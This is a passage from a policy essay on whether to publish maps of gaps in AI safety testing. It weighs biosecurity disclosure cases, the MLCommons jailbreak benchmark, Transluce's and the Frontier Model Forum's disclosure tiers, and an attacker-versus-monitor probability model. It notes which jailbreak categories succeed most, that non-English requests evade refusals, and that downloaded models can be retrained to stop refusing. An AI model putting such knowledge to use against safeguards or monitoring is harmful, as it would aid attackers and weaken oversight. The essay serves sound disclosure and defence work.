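The last row contains the clearest case of a weakness that nobody can fix. A developer can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a weakness in them lasts as long as anyone keeps the files. But an attacker who has the files can retrain the model to stop refusing. That is more dependable than searching for an untested cell, so a map helps attackers least in this case.

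Developing a fix for an online assistant may take months, even though installing it takes hours. That is a reason to keep the map from attackers while the developer works, and also a reason for the developer to start early. Withholding the map helps only if the developer uses the time to work on a fix, and a developer who doesn't know about a gap, or feels no pressure to examine it, won't start.

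The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, argues that some organisations should still stay silent because outsiders have little to teach them. An army, for example, would learn little about laying landmines by publishing their location. AI developers are in a different position because outside testers could fill some of the gaps in their testing.

### A paper on the US milk supply

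In 2005 Lawrence Wein of Stanford University and his graduate student Yifan Liu wrote a paper on how terrorists might poison the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. The dispute over its publication is less famous than others in biology but closer to the dispute about maps, because the paper described where an existing system was poorly defended and urged people to defend it better.

CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds* reports that Wein had first discussed the work with the dairy industry and with officials from the White House and the departments of health and homeland security, in autumn 2004. A health official then asked for the paper. Wein sent it, heard nothing back and assumed there was no problem. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) planned to publish the paper in late May 2005, but Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary of health, asked the journal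 not to, calling the paper a "road map for terrorists".

The journal agreed to a delay, but journalists already had advance copies, and on 30 May Wein summarised his conclusions in the *New York Times*. PNAS published the paper on 28 June, after Academy and government officials met. According to *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005), the journal had made no substantive changes. The health department still objected, and its spokesman told reporters that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences.

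Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, defended the decision in an editorial. He wrote that terrorists could already find all the critical information through a simple web search. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Bioterrorism*, he also warned that if only government contractors did such studies, and only in secret, the government could badly overestimate or underestimate a danger. He already knew of scientists who planned to challenge the paper.

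Some of the criticism appeared in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, a collection of workshop papers. Milton Leitenberg, an expert on biological weapons, disputed how easily terrorists could obtain the toxin. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association wrote that the industry had been working on this threat since 2002, when the Food and Drug Administration raised it. Dairy farmers and processors had adopted new standards for sealing milk tankers, and processing plants had made changes that he believed removed most of the danger. Unpublished research, some of it from the 1950s, had also found that ordinary processing protected milk much better than Wein had assumed from published studies of other foods.

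Detlefsen's account supports withholding, because it suggests that an industry can close gaps quietly. It also shows that when the work is secret, outsiders may be unable to tell it from neglect. Wein had met the industry and the officials in person, yet he told Check that there had been "no perceptible move" by either to take deliberate attacks on food seriously. A regulator or buyer who can't see a coverage map has the same problem, and a developer whose empty cells are secret has less reason to fill them. Similarly, because many of the guidelines for protecting milk were voluntary, Alberts wanted state governments and the public to know about the danger and help get companies to follow them.

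Secrecy can also serve interests other than defence. Detlefsen counted frightening customers among the harms of publication, alongside helping terrorists. A trade association would naturally worry about frightening customers, but a developer could use the same argument to suppress a map that was merely embarrassing.

Simonson wanted to keep terrorists from thinking about milk, but his objection probably also drew attention to the paper. Detlefsen says the story ran in more than 500 newspapers, though some of them would have covered it anyway.

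No attack of this kind has come to light since, but that is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because such attacks were already extremely rare. Leitenberg knew of just two cases since 1945 of anyone deliberately adding a germ or toxin to the US food supply. The paper also gave more detail than a coverage map would, since it worked through a particular attack and estimated the number of victims. A list of untested cells gives both attackers and defenders less to act on.

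### The bird flu papers and the value of waiting

In 2011 two teams of scientists, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on what affects how easily H5N1 bird flu spreads. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it has killed roughly half of those known to have caught it. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee, to review the papers. An official statement, reproduced by the National Academies, called such research critically important for preparing for a pandemic but warned that some of the information could be misused.

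In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the main conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. It could not compel them to do so. California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research* reported that the editors took the request seriously but disliked it. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, said that flu researchers needed the full details and that the journal was discussing how to give them access. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, had defended the milk paper six years earlier.

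Flu researchers paused this kind of work in January 2012. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a practical way to get the missing details to everyone who needed them. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and heard more about the risks and benefits. It then voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

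These papers are a more distant parallel because the board was worried about a method, but the case illustrates the argument from irreversibility well. The board could ask for details to be left out and later change its mind. If the journals had published everything in December and the board had decided in March that this was a mistake, it would have been too late to withhold the details.

An invented example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a publisher thinks a map has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case publishing it now would do 10 units of good, and a 20% chance of helping attackers, in which case it would do 20 units of harm. Waiting a year would reduce the good to 9 units and leave the harm unchanged.

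| What the publisher does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Publishes now | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Waits, finds out whether the map is safe, and publishes only if it is | 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 |
| Waits, learns nothing, and publishes anyway | 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 |

Publishing now has a positive expected result, and waiting is best here only because the publisher learns something in the meantime. If the delay halved the benefit, waiting to find out would have an expected result of 0.8 × 5 = 4, no better than publishing at once. In both biology disputes, the delay produced information. The board received clearer manuscripts, and the Academy learned that milk processing had improved since 2001. With a coverage map, the obvious way to learn more is to test the empty cells. The argument therefore supports a delay with a testing plan and an end date much better than it supports indefinite secrecy.

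Waiting can do irreversible harm too. A health service might buy an assistant during that year without knowing that nobody had tested it on self-harm in Hausa, and publishing the map later would not help a patient the assistant had already failed. A publisher also cannot count on keeping the map secret. Journalists had the milk paper before the government objected, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference before the board reviewed them. If a secret map leaks, attackers may get it before most defenders do.

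A map of gaps in the testing of specific products can soon lose its value to attackers, because developers replace their leading models every few months, but gaps across a whole language or type of attack may last for years.

### When one success is enough

Harm from fraud depends roughly on how many attempts succeed, so developers can reduce it by making success rarer. A low success rate is less reassuring when a single attack with a weapon could kill thousands of people. Opponents of publication can argue that even a tiny increase in the chance of such an attack outweighs a great deal of convenience for testers and buyers.

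High stakes alone don't favour secrecy, however. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that greater potential harm increases both the security benefits and the security risks of disclosure. If publishing a gap in tests for chemical weapons leads a developer to find and fix a serious weakness, it may prevent the same catastrophe that opponents of publication fear. Those opponents also need some reason to think that attackers would gain more than defenders.

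Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot is also still far from carrying out an attack. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and equipment, but the only anthrax it obtained was a harmless strain used to make vaccines, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. Al-Qaeda had scientific articles but lacked skilled people. Al-Zawahiri wrote in 1999 that finding a specialist would be the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed, but his specialists then let him down. A chatbot that gave expert help would supply part of what he was missing, so these failures are less reassuring about AI than they first appear.

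The argument from catastrophe has some force, but in the forty-cell grid it applies only to the ten cells for chemical weapons, seven of which are empty. Only a few developers and government institutes could safely test those seven, and a mapmaker could tell them about the gaps privately. The self-harm row has five empty cells, and the person most at risk there is usually the user. Hiding those cells would do little to hinder attackers, but it would deprive hospitals of a lot of useful information.

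## The case for publishing part of the map

The chemical-weapons and self-harm rows of the forty-cell grid carry such different risks that a single rule for the whole map would probably be wrong for one of them. The middle position is to make three separate choices about each part of a map: how much detail to give, who receives it, and when. A publisher could tell everyone today that tests for chemical weapons are scarce outside English, give developers the exact cells, and decide in a year whether anyone else should have them.

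Publishing part of the map works best if the entries that help buyers and testers are mostly different from the ones that help attackers. Some entries, such as gaps in the fraud tests for a named product, help both, and the publisher still has to give up some benefit or accept some risk. Governments have not settled what to publish and what to withhold. A summary of discussions among evaluators from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes what they should share as "an open question".

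One possible plan for the grid treats its rows in three ways:

| Row | Everyone, now | Developers and government testers, now | Everyone, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and self-harm | All 20 cells | All 20 cells | Nothing left to release |
| Fraud | "Thinly tested outside English" | All ten cells | All ten cells, after six months |
| Chemical weapons | "Thinly tested outside English" | All ten cells | Each cell once testers have filled it |

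The public would see eight of the twenty empty cells immediately and five more after six months. The seven empty cells for chemical weapons would stay restricted.

But vague wording hides less than it seems to. Suppose the publisher also announces that testers have done little on multi-turn attacks outside English. Eight cells in the fraud and chemical-weapons rows fit that description. A reader who guessed that all eight were empty would be right about seven and nearly right about the eighth, which has thin coverage. Vague wording hides the details only when the gaps are scattered, and in this grid they are clustered.

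### The MLCommons scheme

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems, published an unusually detailed scheme for partial release in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested each of eight models that anyone can download on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and then on the same requests rewritten with jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

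| Subject | What the public sees | What only approved reviewers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks outside the benchmark | Multi-turn attacks, attacks through images and other media, attacks on agents that use tools, and several others | Nothing further |
| Attacks inside it | A taxonomy of 17 mechanisms, in eight categories | Which mechanisms the 12 attacks use, and the prompts and code |
| Results for each named model | An overall grade and the change under attack | Results by hazard and by category of attack |
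| Results for each hazard | One figure for all eight models together | A figure for each model |
| Judging | Scoring rules and error rates | The judging models, their instructions and their thresholds |

The first row is an area-level coverage map, which MLCommons publishes. The second row is closer to a cell-level map with the labels removed. Each attack belongs to exactly one mechanism, and each of the eight categories has at least one attack. The 12 attacks must therefore cover between 8 and 12 of the 17 mechanisms, which leaves between five and nine untested. Readers can work out that these gaps exist but not which mechanisms are untested. MLCommons hides the list partly to avoid spreading techniques that work and partly so that developers can't prepare for the chosen attacks alone. Outside testers who want to fill the gaps can't see them unless MLCommons approves them as reviewers.

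The published results arguably help attackers more than that list would. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, while encoding tricks and several other categories did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. An attacker deciding where to start would learn more from this comparison than from knowing that nobody had tested a particular mechanism. MLCommons presumably accepts the risk because the categories are broad and already known from published research.

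Pooling the results protects individual models, but it also hides the differences between them, which matter most to a buyer. Before any jailbreaking, 7 of 192 answers (3.65%) to requests about indiscriminate weapons were unsafe. A company choosing between the eight models can't tell whether one model gave all seven unsafe answers or seven models gave one each.

MLCommons anonymised the results in version 0.5 of the benchmark, released in October 2025, but named every model in version 1.0 after giving developers 14 days' notice. Developers could refuse publication only where a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. But the panel contains no closed commercial models, partly because their terms of service may forbid such tests, so MLCommons has not yet tried this policy on the companies with the most reason to object.

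### Six criteria and a rule about accuracy

Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each hazard by its worst realistic harm. They considered six things: how severe the harm would be, how many people it could reach, whether anyone could reverse it, whether the content has a lawful use, whether attackers lack information or physical resources, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are. Two rows of the forty-cell grid differ on most of these.

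| Criterion | Chemical weapons | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Death | Injury or death |
| Scale | Possibly thousands of people in one attack | Usually one person at a time, though among many users |
| Reversibility | None | Often none |
| Lawful use | Some, in chemistry and public safety | Plenty, in health care and crisis support |
| Attacker's bottleneck | Partly information, partly materials and skill | Usually no attacker |
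| Likely actors | Few, some of them skilled | Mostly users in distress |

The fifth criterion matters a great deal, because a map that leads attackers to more information changes little if they already know what to do and lack only materials. Maple and colleagues concluded that specialised knowledge is a real barrier to building indiscriminate weapons, and they expect never to publish more for this hazard than figures pooled across all the models.

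All six criteria concern harm, and none covers who would benefit from publication. Child sexual exploitation received as much scrutiny as weapons, because it is the only one of the eleven categories whose content has no lawful purpose. Even so, the child-safety experts MLCommons consulted in Europe and North America advised that separate results for each model would be valuable to organisations that respond to such exploitation. MLCommons now expects to publish those results in future. An organisation that knows which model is producing the material can press its maker or warn others about it, which it could not do with only a pooled figure.

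MLCommons adopted a member's suggestion to publish a model's results for a single hazard only with margins of error. Version 1.0 can't meet this condition for any hazard.

The sample is small, as each model answered only 24 plain requests per hazard. If a model gave three unsafe answers, the observed rate would be 12.5%, but a standard 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 4% to 31%.

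The other is the automated judge, which uses language models to decide which answers are unsafe. When the researchers compared it with human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. Those rates can't hold throughout the benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers everywhere would have reported at least that share of all answers as unsafe, and this one reported 18.65% under attack. Its error rates evidently vary with the material, so nobody can correct the figure for one model and one hazard with simple arithmetic.

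MLCommons currently withholds the separate results for most hazards because they are not accurate enough, and it plans to release them once it can measure them better. The danger of publishing is a lasting obstacle only for weapons. Accuracy is also an issue for a coverage map, but a simpler one. Before publishing an empty cell under a company's name, the publisher should ask the company whether it ran a test that it never reported.

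### Tiers for biological tests

Most of MLCommons' scheme concerns what the public can see, while the Frontier Model Forum pays more attention to trusted outsiders. Its advice on biological evaluations has a public tier, a private tier for those responsible for a model's safety, and a middle tier for "trusted networks". These networks include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. They would receive detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and full descriptions of the threats a test addresses.

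The Forum starts from the precautionary rule that information moves to a wider group only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. Information about a model's specific weaknesses begins in the private tier and can move outward after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months. Before then, someone may tell the trusted networks that a model can be exploited, without identifying the model or the method.

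The Forum marks many items as dependent on results. For instance, developers should normally name the models they tested, but they may withhold a name if the results reveal a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. If developers name models only after reassuring results, readers can learn to treat a missing name as a sign of an alarming one. A developer can avoid this by deciding what to publish before it runs the test, but then it can't change that decision if the result is dangerous.

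Coverage maps largely avoid this problem because an empty cell has no result. The Forum's advice to publish a study's limitations makes no exception for alarming results, and a statement that nobody tested multi-turn conversations about biology would count as a limitation. A list of exact untested combinations looks more like a full description of threats, which the Forum would share only with trusted networks.

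### The DNA-screening paper

The Forum's tiers are recommendations, but a similar arrangement has been used in biology. Companies that make custom DNA use software to check orders for anything dangerous. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and co-authors reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*) that this software could miss some dangerous proteins redesigned by AI tools. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on fixes that greatly improved detection but did not make it perfect.

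The public paper reports the gap, its rough size and how much the fixes helped. The authors withheld the data and code that would most help someone trying to evade screening. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls access to them. Researchers apply to IBBIS, explaining who they are and why they need the material. Experts review each application, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard and can later release items that have become harmless. The arrangement provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

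One argument for publishing the bird flu papers in full was that no such channel existed. IBBIS provides one, at least for a small body of material with few likely readers.

The case is only a partial model for coverage maps. Wittmann and his co-authors had a demonstrated weakness, knew which companies could fix it, and could measure whether the fixes worked. For an empty cell on a coverage map, testers would also have to find out before publication whether any weakness exists. The team also revealed the general nature of the gap to everyone, accepting some attention hazard so that other biologists and policymakers would know that screening needed work.

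### When early warning helps

Private warning makes sense when the person warned can do something about the problem. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, separates two kinds of problem on this basis. One is a *security vulnerability*, a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that could give malicious actors real help in the near term, and that has a feasible technical fix. This includes the most serious safeguard failures, such as a jailbreak that works on almost any request. Transluce will normally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer while the developer makes a good-faith effort to fix the flaw.

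Transluce classifies most of the other problems it finds as *behavioural flaws*, including flattery, manipulation, hate speech and poor responses to people with mental health problems. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It asks whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Publishing these flaws may help customers choose a safer product without giving malicious actors much they can use.

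The absence of a fix can count for or against publication. If a chatbot handles distressed users badly and nobody knows how to correct it, waiting protects no one, so users should hear about it now. But Transluce may permanently withhold details that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, especially when the flaw is in a downloadable model that nobody can repair. Users can protect themselves by avoiding the chatbot, but the potential victims of a weapon have no such choice.

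The policy covers flaws that Transluce has discovered, so neither category includes untested areas, but the same reasoning applies to them. A gap in self-harm testing resembles a behavioural flaw, since a health service that learns of it can choose another product. The public can do little about a gap in tests for chemical weapons, but a developer can run the missing tests.

Transluce wrote the policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The forum's other founding members include the evaluation group METR, the research organisation RAND and SecureBio. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's main provisions. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the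 vulnerabilities they find, but an evaluator can meet that requirement without any policy on describing what it left untested.

### Delay, and proof that nobody changed the map

The schemes differ on timing. Transluce allows 60 days for a security vulnerability, the Frontier Model Forum suggests 12 months for a biological one, and Wittmann's team waited until fixes were ready. None of these timings is easy to apply to a map. Sixty days is very little time to recruit Hausa speakers, write a good set of self-harm tests and run them. Many leading models would be replaced within twelve months. A product-level map released then could still help a regulator find out what a developer had neglected, but it would be too late for most buyers.

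A publisher could instead release each cell after an event, such as the completion of a test, or on a set date if nobody has run the test by then. Without that date, a developer could keep a cell secret indefinitely by never testing it.

Delay also makes a map harder to trust, because a publisher who withholds it for a year could quietly remove an embarrassing entry before releasing it. A *cryptographic commitment* makes such changes detectable. Robert Hooke used a crude version in 1676, when he announced his law of springs as a Latin anagram and withheld the solution for two years. This let him show later that he had the idea early, without giving it away at the time. But some anagrams have several solutions, so a dishonest scientist could have waited to see which one turned out to be true, then claimed it.

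Modern commitments use a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short string. One common function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The publisher computes the map's hash, posts it in a public place that records the date, and keeps the map private. When the map comes out, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the posted one.

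A small map needs extra protection, because a reader can guess its contents and hash each guess. If an attacker knows the file's format and the status of all but ten cells in the forty-cell grid, and each of those ten is tested, thin or untested, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible maps. An ordinary computer can hash them all almost instantly and find the one that matches the published hash. The publisher can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and revealing the number only when the map comes out. An attacker would then have to guess the number as well as the map.

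The publisher can also hash each cell separately, adding a different random number to each, and post all forty hashes. It could then show a hospital the self-harm cells for Hausa and prove that they came from the original map, while keeping the chemical-weapons cells secret. Two developers who received different cells could each check theirs against the same public list.

A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed. The map may have been wrong from the start, and the publisher may never release it. A dishonest publisher could post hashes of several different maps and later reveal the most flattering one. A numbered public register would expose the extra entries, and an independent organisation with a copy of the map could release it on the promised date if the publisher refused.

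Maple and colleagues recommend timestamped submissions as one way to settle disputes and preserve researchers' credit. Evaluators can also commit to a plan before testing begins. Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a step-by-step protocol, they register the plan and later explain any departures from it. If the plan listed Hausa but the final report covered only English and French, readers could see that the evaluators had dropped a language and ask why.

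### Who counts as vetted

If only some people may read a map, someone has to choose them, and the choice can defeat the purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's trusted networks include other AI developers, who could use a map to learn which tests to expect. A hospital in northern Nigeria does not obviously belong to any group on the Forum's list. MLCommons promises access to authorised auditors and researchers, but Maple and colleagues mention only one outside look at its attack code, by a member of the consortium.

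Independence from developers matters because a reviewer who depends on a company may be slow to object when it wants to keep an embarrassing gap secret. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about testers who work inside AI companies, proposes that these testers should not be owned or governed by a leading AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

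Written rules can still leave large gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1 for asking only whether an evaluator works for the developer "simultaneously" with the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or who is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals commonly also ask about recent years, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asks about the previous 48 months. The longer period seems clearly better for anyone who helps decide what the public may read.

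But independence and discretion are different qualities. A professor with no ties to industry might leave a confidential map on an unsecured laptop, and a developer's security team might guard it well. Readers of a restricted map need discretion, a reason to see it and the ability to use it, while the person who decides which parts stay restricted needs independence most of all.

Public bodies are still working out which outside evaluators to trust. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an EU AI Office workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because developers now either test their own systems or choose who does.

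### Leaks, cost and small testers

Every additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking the map in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten readers and about 40% with fifty. A publisher who wants many testers to fill the gaps therefore can't count on keeping the whole map secret for long. Giving each reader only the relevant cells limits what any one leak reveals, but a reader who sees only a few cells is less able to notice a hazard missing from the map.

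Vetting also costs money for as long as the material stays restricted. Someone has to check applications, store the material securely, answer complaints and decide when to release it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to support its part in the DNA-screening case, but most teams that make coverage maps have no such backer. Onuoha and colleagues, a team of three, could publish a table far more easily than they could vet its readers. A shared host, perhaps a clearinghouse like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposes, could handle vetting for many small teams. Until one exists, these teams will often have to choose between publishing an entry that would otherwise be restricted and showing it to nobody.

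In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers who discover jailbreaks lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies. Companies run reward programmes, but researchers may need to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement to join. If publishers of restricted maps set the same conditions, they would exclude many of the people best placed to fill the empty cells. A nurse in Kano who speaks Hausa may know more about how people there describe suicidal feelings than anyone at a large testing company, but is much less likely to be on a list of trusted experts.

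An open application process like the one at IBBIS would help if reviewers based the level of vetting on which cells an applicant asked to see. A Hausa-speaking nurse doesn't need a security clearance to test models on self-harm. Strict vetting for the seven empty chemical-weapons cells would exclude hardly any useful testers, because so few people could test those cells safely.

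## What a map adds to what attackers can find by testing

The harm from publishing a map depends on how much work it saves attackers. An attacker who can find a weak area in a minute by trying requests gains almost nothing from reading that nobody has tested it. The same information could be valuable if every failed request costs money or risks exposure.

### The data that US agencies took offline

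After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies removed maps and other geographical data from their websites, with little time and not much guidance on what to remove. Two agencies that produce such data then asked RAND how much it would really help terrorists. RAND's *Mapping the Risks* (2004) recommends three tests for officials to apply in order:

1. Would the information help someone choose a target or plan an attack?
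2. Could an attacker easily get it elsewhere, including by going to look at the site?
3. How much security would withholding it bring, and what would the public lose?

The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices that published geographical information. From these they picked 629 datasets that looked likely to contain something sensitive and applied the first two tests to them.

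| Judgement | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant to an attacker at first glance | 493 | 78% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

Most of the drop came from asking people who understood attacks. RAND's data experts made the first judgement alone, and its targeting experts made the second after working through a series of imagined attacks. For example, the government's inventory of toxic chemical releases names factories that handle dangerous substances, but the targeting experts rated it low because an attacker would want other information first and many other sources gave the same facts. Agencies had already withdrawn or restricted 39 of the datasets that RAND identified. RAND advised them to reconsider 35 of these, all except the four in the third row.

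The ratings are expert opinion rather than measurements, and RAND could not open two of the four most sensitive datasets because they were password-protected. Still, the ratings are a reason not to judge a document by how alarming it looks.

RAND also found that attackers adapt. If they lack details about one site, they can choose another or use a cruder weapon that needs less precision. They had plenty of public information for choosing a target but very little for planning an attack on it, such as the layout inside a plant or its current security. RAND therefore wanted officials to look hardest at information useful for planning an attack, whereas a coverage map mostly contains the kind used to choose a target.

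Much of a coverage map would also fail the second test. Yu and colleagues published their coding of all 210 benchmarks, so a reader can rebuild a rough map from it. Attackers can also try requests on a chatbot, just as they could go and look at the site. The exception is information about tests that a developer ran but never reported.

RAND made an exception for weak points that are not obvious, such as a single junction on which a whole power grid depends. Its study also excluded new information that someone might create by combining sources. Both limits matter here because a coverage map combines scattered facts and may reveal a gap that nobody had noticed, even if each paper behind it is harmless.

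On the third test, RAND found no accepted way to quantify what the public would lose. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), a summary of the study, gives examples: fishing crews need accurate charts, and people who live near a dangerous site need to know where it is.

### First attempts and repeated attempts

RAND treated direct observation as one source of information among many. In Peter Swire's 2004 model of disclosure, the number of times an attacker can try matters most. The model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, starts from two slogans that can't both be right everywhere. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime poster warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire sorts disclosures by how much they help each side:

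| | Little help to defenders | A lot of help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain: the information is already out | Open source: publish and let others find the flaws |
| A lot of help to attackers | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell defenders, if possible without telling attackers |

People who want to publish a coverage map put it in the top right box, while those who want to withhold it put it in the bottom left. Those who want to publish only part of it mostly see it as information sharing.

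Secrecy works much better against a first attack than a repeated one. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain why computers so often differ from military bases. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but then the trespasser's friends know where it is, and one of them can post its position on the internet. The defender can recover some of the advantage by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks, so that even "a perfect map from last time" is no help.

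Anyone can send a chatbot requests all day and share the results with other people, so its weak spots probably won't stay secret for long. Retraining the model moves some of them, but attackers can soon start searching again.

Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected in a mailing-list reply that Swire was using the word "attack" for two different activities: finding flaws in a program and breaking into someone else's computer (Aitel, 2004). He explained that researchers usually look for flaws in their own copy of a program, which they control entirely and can run as often as they like. The objection is a good one, and the same distinction applies to AI products. An attacker can experiment on a downloaded model in private, but has to send requests to an online assistant through its provider, who may be watching.

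Swire's model also has a variable for how much an attacker learns from each attempt. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, warned that this is hard to estimate, and that defenders who guess too low will think they have weeks when they don't. Swire agreed. Some chatbot refusals reveal nothing, while others show the attacker which word to change.

### A worked example

CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, says anyone protecting a system should aim to make the attacker do more work and make the attack easier to notice. Withholding a map could do both, because an attacker who needs more tries has more chances to get caught.

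Cryptographers can calculate how much effort it takes to guess a random key. *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), gives this as one reason to rely on secret keys rather than secret methods. Nobody can calculate as reliably how much effort it would take to work out what a secret map contains, but an invented example shows which facts matter.

Suppose a map has 100 cells, of which 40 are untested. If 30% of the untested cells and 10% of the tested ones are weak, there are 12 + 6 = 18 weak cells. Suppose also that an attacker can tell whether a cell is weak with one request. An attacker without the map who picks cells at random succeeds 18% of the time and needs 1 ÷ 0.18, or about 5.6, tries on average to find a weak cell. An attacker with the map tries only untested cells, succeeds 30% of the time and needs about 3.3 tries.

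Now suppose that after each failed try there is a 10% chance that the provider catches the attacker and shuts them out for good. Let *p* be the chance that a try succeeds and *c* the chance of capture after a failure. Each try ends in success with probability *p*, in capture with probability *c*(1 − *p*), or in another try. The chance of succeeding before capture is therefore

*p* ÷ (*p* + *c*(1 − *p*)).

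This gives about 69% without the map and 81% with it. Changing the chance of capture changes the result a great deal:

| Chance of capture after each failure | Success without the map | Success with the map |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 96% | 98% |
| 10% | 69% | 81% |
| 50% | 31% | 46% |
| 100% | 18% | 30% |

If nobody is watching, attackers eventually succeed with or without the map, but the map saves them about two tries. That saves two cents if each try costs one cent, or more than two months if each try takes a month of laboratory work. If someone is watching closely, the map raises an attacker's chance of success by half or more.

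The provider can read the map too, and watch the untested cells more closely. If the chance of capture in those cells doubled to 20%, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 81% to 68% with the map and from 69% to 62% without it. This would cut the map's advantage to the attacker by about half.

The example probably exaggerates that advantage, because real attackers don't pick at random. If an attacker's hunches already succeeded 25% of the time, the map would cut the average from 4 tries to 3.3. The example also assumes that untested cells are three times as likely to be weak as tested ones. If 18% of both tested and untested cells were weak, the map would be no use to an attacker. If tested cells were more likely to be weak, the map would direct the attacker to the wrong cells.

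### Whether untested cells are weaker

Most of the evidence comes from comparing languages, because testers have examined English much more than any other. In Gaikwad's small experiment of September 2026, 9.3% of the translated requests got unsafe answers, while none of the English ones did. If the true rates were equal, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 800 studies.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* also shows that the model failed more often when a request came with background text. Gaikwad drew 100 requests from the benchmark but dropped the 25 about copyright because they measured ability. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. The remaining 75 were 50 simple requests and 25 with a passage of background text. In the five other languages, the model gave unsafe answers to 11 of 250 simple requests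 (4.4%) and to 24 of 125 with background text (19.2%). This difference was larger than any difference between the five languages, and someone who knew only that a language was untested would have missed it.

With these figures in place of the invented ones, an attacker who picked among the six languages at random would have needed about 12.9 tries on average, and one who knew to skip English about 10.7. The map would again have saved roughly two tries. An attacker who never thought to try another language would have failed every time, but anyone who reads about jailbreaks has been able to learn this trick since 2023.

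Other studies find weaker protection outside English, though the size of the difference varies. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of published research, concludes that safety failures increase significantly in languages with little training text. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) sorted 18 languages into four tiers by available resources and found a sharp change in safety between the second and third tiers in every model they tested. An attacker could guess much of that pattern from how much text each language has online.

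AI institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union found a smaller difference when they jointly tested two downloadable models in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). They used over 6,000 newly translated prompts, and human reviewers could overrule the automated judge. Protection was slightly weaker outside English, but stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English results. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged, although both have plenty of training text. The results come from a single run in each language.

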